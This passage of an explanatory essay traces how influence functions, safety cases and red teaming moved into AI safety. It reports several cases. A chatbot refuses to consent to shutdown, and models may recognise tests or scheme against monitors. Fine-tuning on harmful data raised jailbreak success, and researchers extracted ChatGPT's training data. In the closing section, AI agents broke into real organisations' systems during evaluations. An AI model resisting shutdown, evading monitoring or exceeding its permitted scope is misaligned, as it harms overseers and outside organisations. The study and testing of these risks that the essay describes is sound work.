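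Basu and colleagues also found a problem with their standard, which was to retrain the model without a given photograph. When they trained their ImageNet model slightly longer without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Retraining without a photograph therefore measures the effect of extra training as well as that of the missing photograph, and the extra training can easily matter more. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures for validating the scores.

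Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts. Two are errors in the calculation, which come from assuming a straight line and from approximating the Hessian. The other three are differences in what is being compared:

- Retraining usually starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained model.
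- Damping holds the weights near their current values.
- The formula leaves out the effect of further training.

Across a range of tasks, these three differences accounted for most of the disagreement.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how a trained network would change if one example counted less while a penalty discouraged changes to the network's other predictions and its weights. They trained five networks on handwritten digits, then left out 20 random examples, one at a time. The correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Their correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, although for one network the rank correlation was only 0.52. With only 20 examples, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation above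 0.44 or below −0.44 about one time in 20, so most of the retraining correlations are hard to distinguish from zero.

They concluded that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". This defence is partly convincing, because nobody who asks about a training example wants to measure the effect of extra training. It is weaker when somebody must decide whether to delete a dataset and retrain from scratch, because that decision depends on what retraining would do, and the PBRF is no substitute for knowing that.

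### Large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method at Anthropic to models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous record of 300 million. They treated each layer separately and replaced its part of the Hessian with a combination of much smaller tables. On a model with 810 million weights, this matched the PBRF about as well as the standard method did and was far faster. They didn't compare the scores with retraining, which would have taken too much compute, and they left open how well the PBRF captures what people want to know about training.

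One of their test cases was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which Hal, a ship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues took such results as a sign that the model was imitating what it had read rather than planning in any sophisticated way.

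Based on the scores, no single passage seemed to be responsible for a response. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the response. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. No passage scored that high for any of the eight responses plotted.

The shutdown result is suggestive but far from an explanation. Grosse and colleagues analysed models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so their scores can show why a response was possible but not why the assistant gave it. The assistant was also larger than any of the four models they studied. In their main examples, they left out passages whose influence came from only a few words because these often looked irrelevant, though they didn't know whether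 the influence was real or an error. Leaving these passages out could make the method look more reliable than it is.

Influence functions did much worse on a practical safety task. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. This raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%, while harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. They then tested how often each of four methods picked a harmful example as the most influential. Three were influence methods, one of which omits the Hessian, and the fourth was a baseline that looks for training examples with similar activations.

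| Share of harmful examples | Picking at random | Influence methods | Similar activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

The last row matters most, since harmful examples would probably be rare in real training data. Two of the influence methods scored below 1% there, far worse than chance, so they must have systematically favoured the wrong examples. Li and colleagues did not test the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, which might have done better. *Usable XAI* (2024) implemented it on open models with up to 13 billion weights, but used an easier test, which prompted a model with the opening of a training document and checked whether that document ranked near the top.

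### Training-data attribution in 2025 and 2026

Influence functions are now one of several methods for training-data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The best recent evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing training data, as influence functions were meant to, comes from *MAGIC* (2025). When researchers dropped a random 1% of the data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation near 1 with the results of retraining, while the correlation for older methods was often below 0.4. MAGIC's predictions were worse when they dropped 20%. Like the older methods, MAGIC assumes that the model's response is proportional to the change in the data, so this assumption can't be the main reason the older methods fail for small changes.

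Comparisons on practical tasks are less encouraging. *DATE-LM* (2025), which tests tasks such as filtering toxic data and finding the source of facts, found that no method was best at everything and that simple baselines without attribution were sometimes good enough. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted examples. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and present the PBRF as a more realistic formulation. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem". Their alternative briefly trains the model towards and away from its own output,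 then measures which training examples the model predicts better or worse.

A high score can also be hard to interpret. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on language models' original training data didn't check whether high-scoring examples had the property of interest. The passage about Hal, for instance, might score highly because it is a conversation rather than because of the pleading.

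*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a small language model learns grammar, checked its influence scores by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. Even so, the paper warns that the scores may not predict how large an effect removal will have, and that they can miss redundancy. If fifty stories teach a model the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though the fifty together are decisive.

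Some researchers now use influence scores inside other methods. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses them to weight each example when calculating a steering direction, and *Concept Influence* (2026) combines attribution with interpretability. For safety work, the most defensible use is to shortlist training examples that might explain a behaviour, then retrain a smaller model with those examples changed or removed. The scores alone are poor grounds for blaming a particular dataset, partly because there are many methods to choose from. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim.

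### Answers to the six questions

1. Expectations didn't rise before all comparison with baselines, because Koh and Liang included several in their first paper. They rose ahead of any test on large networks. Basu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people sometimes believed the method would work for deep networks, although it had succeeded on very few. This was overvaluation by extrapolation, and it was milder than in the case of sparse autoencoders.

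2. Expectations fell in 2020 because the scores disagreed with retraining, as the hype cycle predicts. The results of Li and colleagues were a second setback in 2024, this time against a simple baseline on a safety task.

3. Use recovered, but for a new and narrower claim. In 2017 the question was what would happen without a training example. By 2023 it was which examples push a trained model towards a response while the model stays close to its current state. The formula had changed little, and much of the recovery came from redefining success. Gartner's slope of enlightenment, on which better products win users back, describes only the faster approximations that Grosse and colleagues introduced. MAGIC comes closer to keeping the original promise, but as a competitor to the older methods.

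4. The main papers give little sign that statisticians helped with the adaptation. Koh and Liang worked from the published literature, and the approximation that made large models feasible came from research on training neural networks. The closest thing to a meeting place was a conference on AI and statistics, where Giordano and colleagues presented related work. Critics and supporters within AI did talk to each other, and both Basu's and Bae's teams thanked Koh for discussions. None of these papers reports anything flowing back to statistics.

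5. A formula was enough to carry the method across. The word "influence" came with it and changed its meaning on the way, from the derivative of an estimator to the effect of retraining and then to the PBRF. Anyone who reads that a passage was "most influential" will probably assume the second meaning, which is the one with the weakest support in large networks.

6. The original conditions came across in writing but not in practice. Koh and Liang stated that the loss should have a single lowest point and that training should reach it, so nobody needed a statistician to point this out. Later researchers dropped both conditions because large networks can't meet them. Statisticians with 24 cases could also check every score by refitting the model, whereas Grosse and colleagues could not afford to retrain even once. That check has since returned in studies of small models, such as the one that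 trained 270 of them.

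## Safety cases, from nuclear and aviation engineering

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants or build military aircraft write one to show that they have found and dealt with the dangers. The value of a safety case depends on the institutions around it because it is a professional practice, unlike sparse autoencoders and influence functions, which came to AI safety as mathematics.

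Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by University of York researchers. Other industries followed, including healthcare and the management of high-rise buildings. In a safety case, a company argues that it has met a goal set by a regulator. The usual British goal is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

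### A small safety case for an AI model

A common notation divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For example, a company that wants to sell access to a small language model might have to argue that the model won't enable a beginner to break into a hospital's computer network.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner can't break in without help on one difficult step | Every known route into the network includes this step, which takes years of practice | Security specialists' study of past break-ins |
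| The model almost never manages this step in tests | The tests copied real hospital systems | No successes in 300 attempts |
| **The model won't do better in use than it did in the tests** | The testers brought out the best it could do | Better instructions and extra training didn't help |
| The company will notice if an attacker finds a way round | Staff review suspicious conversations every day | A trial in which they caught planted attacks |

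The evidence for the second claim is easy to interpret. If the model succeeded 1% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of failing 300 times in a row, so its true success rate is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 straight failures, which is expensive to test but something the company knows how to do.

Today's science can't support the third claim (in bold). A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, or because it recognises the test and behaves differently. The company's extra training is some evidence against both explanations, but there is no established theory for estimating how much ability such efforts can miss, or how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. More testing of the same kind doesn't help, because if the model recognises every test, 30,000 failures are no better evidence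 than 300.

The argument, in the middle column, is the easiest part to leave out. In one published AI safety case, Feakins and colleagues found no argument linking the evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack. Leaving the argument out of the hospital example would hide the weakest step, because a reader would see only 300 failures and a reassuring conclusion.

### What nuclear engineers can calculate

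The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designers of a new reactor to show that its core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The designers can't test this directly, so they list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and multiply the probabilities.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts, and if both fail there is a 20% chance that power won't return before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the yearly probability of core damage by this route is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 4 in a million. But if a flood or a shared fault disables both generators in one power loss out of 200, the probability rises to about 54 in a million, and this route alone takes up more than half of the permitted total.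 At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded generators that were supposed to back one another up.

Such calculations can therefore be badly wrong, but engineers know where to look for the error. They can start a generator thousands of times and count the failures. They can calculate from physics how much heat the fuel gives off after the reactor shuts down, and so how long they have to restore cooling. The commission has also published guidance on which methods, assumptions and approximations are acceptable. A developer of language models can put numbers into the same kind of diagram, but has no comparable source for the probability that a model will hide an ability, and no physics that limits the ways the model could cause harm.

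### Doubts among safety engineers

Safety engineers have long argued about how well safety cases work. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the aircraft's safety case was a chance to find the design flaws behind the fire, but that the people who prepared it did the work badly. They widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

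Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that the format encourages this mistake. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to signs that it isn't. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. In the hospital example, a team writing the safety case might stop after 300 failed attempts, while a team told to find a way in would keep changing its approach until something worked.

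Reviews of the research have also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Such evidence would be hard to get even if safety cases worked well, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has averaged two a decade and safety cases halve the rate. Even at the old rate, there was a 41% chance of a decade with no more than one accident, so a single good decade would be weak evidence that safety cases work. Regulators also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new equipment and stricter inspections, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to any one change.

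Defenders of safety cases answer that these complaints are about bad ones. Feakins and colleagues accept that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company has already decided. They think a proper safety case begins with a search for hazards before anyone builds the system, records what engineers did about each hazard, and stays under review until the system is retired. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the practice rather than abolish it. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014, five years after his report, that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram the argument.

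The military kept using safety cases after such a public failure, which shows that it had confidence in them but not that the confidence was justified. The defence also has the same weakness as Gartner's ghosts and long fuses, because anyone can call a safety case improper after an accident. The defence would be more convincing if assessors graded safety cases when companies submitted them, and the systems with high grades later had fewer accidents.

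### What changed when AI researchers adopted safety cases

Two papers from 2024 brought the method into AI safety. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts possible arguments by type. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that people can reliably control it, or that it is trustworthy. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus* both used these two papers to define "safety case".

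Both papers also justified the borrowing by pointing to other industries. Clymer and colleagues noted that six British industries use safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues mentioned nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Feakins and colleagues object that this reasoning works only if AI developers also adopt the methods those industries use. If developers adopt only the name, the nuclear industry's record is no reason to trust the result. The objection is sound, and it could go further. The use of safety cases in six industries shows that they are workable, but the reviews leave it unclear how much they improved safety.

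According to Feakins and colleagues, the main omission in AI safety cases is most of the system's life cycle. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. Testers fire birds at it, but a successful test is only one part of the argument that it is safe. AI safety cases have mostly started with a finished model and relied on tests that found nothing alarming. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, concentrated on decisions about deployment. A fuller case would also cover what the developer left out of the training data, why it chose a design that makes the model's reasoning easier or harder to read, and how it will respond to problems after release. Buhl and colleagues included training and fine-tuning in their definition of development, so the criticism applies to some of this work more than the rest.

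Some of the differences look like misunderstandings. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning successful safety cases into hard standards, although British industries adopted safety cases partly to avoid fixed rules. They also recommended that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. The AI researchers could have learned this history from a safety engineer. A second document written to find faults is still a sensible reply to Leveson, even though the ministry rejected the older version.

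Some safeguards are hard to transfer even when everyone understands them. Engineers judge a risk by combining its probability with the severity of the harm. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite. They suggest that the "reasonably practicable" principle eases the problem, because a developer can stop when the cost of further precautions would be grossly excessive. But if the harm were infinite, no cost would be excessive. A finite estimate doesn't help much either, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. The principle works for factories because the worst accident is limited and society has some idea of what it will pay to prevent it.

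The example from Feakins and colleagues shows how much safety engineering can contribute and where its limits are. They split the argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe into two parts, one about deception by the model and the other about help with weapons of mass destruction, and give measures for development, deployment and afterwards. To show how risk can be reduced, they cite a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The method cut the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. This is a clearer record of who accepted which risk than most developers have published. The argument still depends on scheming being as rare in use as in the tests, which is the unsupported claim from the hospital example.

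### Who has asked for safety cases, and who has finished one

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have produced "sketches" and "templates", including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The institute could show developers how to write a safety case but couldn't require one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers.

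Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic published three sketches of safety case components in 2024. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to "develop an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Outsiders can later ask for that case, but the commitment contains no evidence about any particular model.

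Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, may be the closest thing to a completed case. It covers the risk that the model would work against the people using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two versions of the report. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis* mentions concerns that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, but this summary is machine-written and so weak evidence for the details. METR has elsewhere distinguished this kind of review from an assessment in which outsiders build the case themselves. An outside review gives some protection against confirmation bias, but the developer still chooses which arguments to make.

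OpenAI went further in its demands after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

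OpenAI's training safety guidelines include some protection against safety that exists only on paper. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on a Chinese financial news site, reports that another member of staff must look for flaws in the argument, write a dissent and estimate the risk separately, and that the training team must reply. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader can each veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected training takes effect. The leader responsible for the run is held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

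The dissent directly answers Leveson, and the vetoes give it a chance of changing a decision. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. Earlier AI safety cases had the opposite gap. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, though he thinks it would be a large improvement. He also worries about "the enumeration pattern", by which he apparently means listing risks one by one. Nuclear engineers use lists too, but physics helps them judge what is missing.

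Three days after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning, which it had stopped when a model gained limited internet access. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* attributes the restart to additional safeguards and doesn't mention a safety case. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Under the guidelines, the company should have checked whether these undermined its argument for continuing. It hasn't published that argument, so outsiders can't tell whether the vulnerabilities undermined it.

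By November the wording had changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced, and describes reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and then to release. These reviews cover more of a model's life, as safety engineers recommend. OpenAI may well have completed safety cases by then, but it had released none that outsiders could examine.

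Outsiders did gain a way to examine parts of the argument. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing this work as "complementing our safety cases". Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

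The strength of the third claim depends largely on the last. Suppose assessors initially think there is a 20% chance that a model sometimes attempts subversion. A clean record lowers that probability to about 2% if monitors would notice such a model 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if they would notice it 30% of the time. A good safety case would state this dependence, so that evidence against the monitoring would automatically weaken the claim about behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports and may say where redactions limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

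### The safety case as a boundary object

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* appeared in 2024, when these developments were just starting. It starts from the premise that applied scientists can't yet make a robust safety case for a highly advanced AI system. Trying to do so is like estimating the risk of a reactor without nuclear physics. The paper proposes using the missing safety case as a goal to guide basic research, as public health problems guided Louis Pasteur's research on microorganisms.

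The safety case would be a boundary object between applied science, basic science and government. Applied scientists would see a document to fill with test results, basic scientists would see a list of unanswered questions, and officials would see a possible legal standard. Applied scientists could explain what the models do and which assumptions their tests depend on, basic scientists could examine those assumptions, and officials could decide how much evidence is enough. In the hospital example, the company needs to know how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. A theorist could ask under what conditions any prediction is possible, and a regulator could refuse approval where those conditions don't hold.

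According to the proposal, some researchers will be hard to bring in. Interpretability researchers already work on questions that applied scientists can follow, but mathematicians who study the foundations of rational agency, though they care about safety, write in a language that few engineers understand. Physicists and neuroscientists may have useful tools without knowing that the field exists, and if they join without learning its concerns, they may simply help to make AI more powerful. The proposed remedy is to translate existing work and deliberately recruit specialists, much as gravitational-wave physicists used ambassadors.

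If the idea worked, a gap in an actual safety argument should sometimes have led to new basic research whose results changed a later argument or a rule. The best candidate so far comes from Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute, whose list of open problems for safety cases includes the question of how far current training encourages deception. Apollo's first claim at OpenAI comes close to answering it. However, Apollo has studied deceptive models for years and could easily have arrived at the question independently. The assessment had also only just begun in November 2026.

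Goodfire, another of the four assessors, will send interpretability researchers to study OpenAI's models during training. That brings fairly basic research into a developer's safety process, but the research existed before anyone wanted it for a safety case. Government researchers have also borrowed from Clymer and colleagues and given developers templates in return. These are real exchanges of vocabulary and format, but there is no clear example yet of all three groups contributing, or of a government turning a scientific result from a safety case into a binding requirement.

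One reason may be that the shared object doesn't fully exist yet. The Californian collectors and professional biologists in Star and Griesemer's study had actual specimens, and the physicists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory had a radar set they could test. By the proposal's own account, a robust safety case for advanced AI is still hypothetical. People can disagree for years about what it means without noticing, as happened when safety engineers took "safety case" to cover a system's whole life while AI researchers took it to concern a decision to release a model. A published case for a weak model, with its gaps marked, would be a better start than a perfect template, because scientists could try to fill the gaps and officials could say whether they would accept the result.

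### Answers to the six questions

1. Expectations rose before any comparison with a baseline. The obvious baseline is the same evidence without the structured argument. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, in effect prefers it, since he thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. An experiment could give reviewers identical evidence with planted flaws, half of them as a safety case and half as a plain report, and count the flaws they find. Without such a test, recommending that developers try safety cases is reasonable, but relying on them because other industries do is overvaluation.

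2. Expectations hadn't fallen by November 2026. Critics had raised serious objections, yet OpenAI adopted the method more fully than before. It did so after accidents with its own agents, and not because anyone had shown that safety cases prevent them. This is either a hype cycle before its peak or a case that doesn't fit the model.

3. There has been no fall to recover from. The job has grown instead, from justifying a model's release to justifying each major stage of its training and use, which is the opposite of the narrowing that the hype cycle predicts.

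4. Specialists from the home discipline took part, but mostly after others had set the direction. The 2024 papers cited safety engineers, and the detailed critique from York came two years later. Feakins and colleagues do present their own AI safety case, so there is now some direct contact. Flow back to nuclear or aviation engineering isn't apparent.

5. The exchange has a definite reduced vocabulary of claims, arguments and evidence, along with the UK institute's sketches and templates. This supports the trading zone model as a description. It also shows the risk of a pidgin, because the words travelled more easily than the practice of managing hazards from the beginning of a design.

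6. The safeguards that a company can impose on itself have started to come across, including a written dissent, named people who answer for the risk, and a rule for pausing when the argument fails. Outside assessors have limited access at one company. The strongest safeguard in nuclear power is an independent regulator who can refuse permission to operate, and no AI developer has had to submit its safety case to one.

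## Red teaming, from the military and computer security

In red teaming, a group thinks and acts like an adversary so that defenders learn their weaknesses before a real enemy does. The US military named it, computer security specialists made it a standard test, and AI companies made it routine within a few years. Its use kept growing throughout, which makes it a good test of the hype cycle's prediction that a popular method will go through a trough before it becomes routine.

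### From war games to computer networks

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites histories that trace the idea back hundreds of years, with roots in warfare and religion. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" when modelling Soviet behaviour, with a "blue team" representing the United States. A red team could question assumptions that a plan's writers took for granted.

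In computer security, the red team attacks a real system. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes NIST, the US standards agency, which defines a red team as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". The same actions would usually be a crime without that authorisation.

Before an attack begins, the red team and the organisation that hired it agree on rules of engagement. These rules set the scope of the test, the kind of adversary to imitate, what the team must not do, its legal protection, and who will hear about any flaws and when (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*). A bank, for example, might let a red team attack its website and staff email for two weeks but forbid it to touch the payment system.

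Security specialists don't treat a red team's result as proof that a system is secure. An auditor works through a list of requirements, while a red team looks for any way in and may stop when it finds one. If a red team fails to get in, that provides only limited reassurance, though the written scope shows what the team was allowed to try. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who think it is may share less about their weaknesses.

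### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned the practice eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. Under this definition, teams that imitate an adversary usually do this work, but they are not required.

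Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises that companies and organisers had described publicly. Five tested particular models (Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Claude), and the sixth was the DEF CON event. The researchers found three kinds of team, each likely to miss different things.

| Team | Time and access | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the company | Few limits on time, and sometimes a model without its safety features | Risks outside the chosen experts' fields |
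| Crowds of paid workers or conference visitors | About 30 to 50 minutes per task, with no access to the model's weights | Harms that take longer to uncover |
| Other language models | As many prompts as the company can afford, usually with full access to the weights | Harms that the automatic grader can't recognise |

The organisers of one crowdsourced red-teaming exercise published its 38,961 attacks so that others could test their models. But some participants who had little time kept eliciting the same kind of harm because it was easy.

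Automated red teaming was already common in research. Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 papers and found that 42 combined trial and error with AI, typically by having a model write test prompts or look for faults in another model's answers. Only 20 relied on people alone. In July 2026 OpenAI went further and trained a model specifically for red teaming. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes existing approaches as a bottleneck because they don't scale.

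Automated tests partly answer an objection from Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming. He told IEEE Spectrum that if the system under test keeps changing, "then we're just chasing the past". A company can rerun an automated attacker on every new version. But automation loses some of what the military wanted from a red team, because an attacker trained to succeed at a fixed set of tasks may never test whether those tasks are the right ones.

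### Comparisons with computer security

Sinha and colleagues drew on a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. No AI paper reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the parties agree on the scope and rules, and none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. The two communities had separate conferences, tools and researchers, so they lacked each other's knowledge.

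These counts may exaggerate the difference in practice. A researcher who publishes a new way to get past a model's safety training has little reason to describe a contract, and companies that negotiate one may not write papers about it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also criticises the field for concentrating on models and neglecting the systems around them. Feffer and colleagues reached related conclusions, but three of them, including Feffer, also worked on *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so the two papers aren't independent.

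Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of security red teaming. They argue mainly that attackers choose the weakest part of a system, whether it is the model or the ordinary software around it. Opponents think that AI differs too much from other software, and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly. They would rather set up separate centres for reporting AI flaws.

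The opponents are right that some familiar procedures don't fit. Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, but after more than a decade of work, researchers still have no reliable defence against images that fool AI classifiers. It is also usually harder to tell whether a model's answer is harmful than whether someone has broken into a network. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaking private information.

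But there is a strong case for borrowing more from computer security in how flaws are reported. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They notified OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later, after which OpenAI made changes. Google later released models with the same weakness. Computer security has an established process for warning everyone a flaw affects, which might have prevented the repetition.

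Security practice would also encourage better baselines. Critics of research on getting past models' safety rules say it often ignores other ways to obtain the same material, such as a web search. If a red team gets a model to explain something already in an encyclopaedia, the team has shown that the model breaks its rules but may not have found a danger.

### One term for different activities

Practitioners describe red teaming in different ways. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, one person at an outsourcing firm described simulating hackers, another participant compared the work to moderating internet content, and a third saw red teams as security guards for AI. Official definitions differ too. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US agency responsible for cybersecurity, defines red teaming as third-party evaluation, which would exclude a company testing its own model with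 GPT-Red.

Red teaming is therefore a plausible boundary object, and its loose meaning has helped different groups to meet. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) held a red-teaming workshop for people from government, companies and universities to help NIST write guidelines. When NIST asked for public comments, even companies experienced in red teaming wanted clearer guidance. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* argues for widening the meaning further so that the public can help judge harms. Feffer and colleagues accept that the term may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but think that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

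Their evidence for the second view is that all six exercises found problems, yet none led a company to withhold its model. Specific examples of what went wrong were published in only half of the cases. Releasing a model after finding problems can be reasonable if the company fixes them first, but the reports often gave too little detail for an outsider to check the fix. Feffer and colleagues add that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that does recommend it often has no power to enforce it.

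The shared term "red teaming" works much better when a red team finds a problem than when it finds none. If a red team shows that a model reveals private data, a developer can treat the leak as a bug, a security specialist as a vulnerability and a regulator as a possible violation, and all three can examine the same output. When a company reports that its red team found nothing serious, readers have no output to examine, and each will imagine a different test.

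Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts to find problems of ten kinds in a model with one serious flaw, and each attempt of the right kind has a 2% chance of exposing it. If the testers make 200 attempts of each kind, they have about a 2% chance (0.98^200) of missing the flaw. If they make just 10 attempts at each of the eight harder kinds and spend the rest on the two easiest, they have about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of missing a flaw of a harder kind. In either case, if the testers missed the flaw, the company could truthfully report 2,000 attempts and no serious problems found.

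Two independent teams could do better with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 6 in common, the second team has found 30% of the first team's flaws. Its 15 are probably about 30% of the total, which suggests 50 flaws in all. The teams have found 29 of them, so about 21 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same easy places, but it would still give a regulator more information than a statement that red teaming took place.

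### Scope rules and the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the access.

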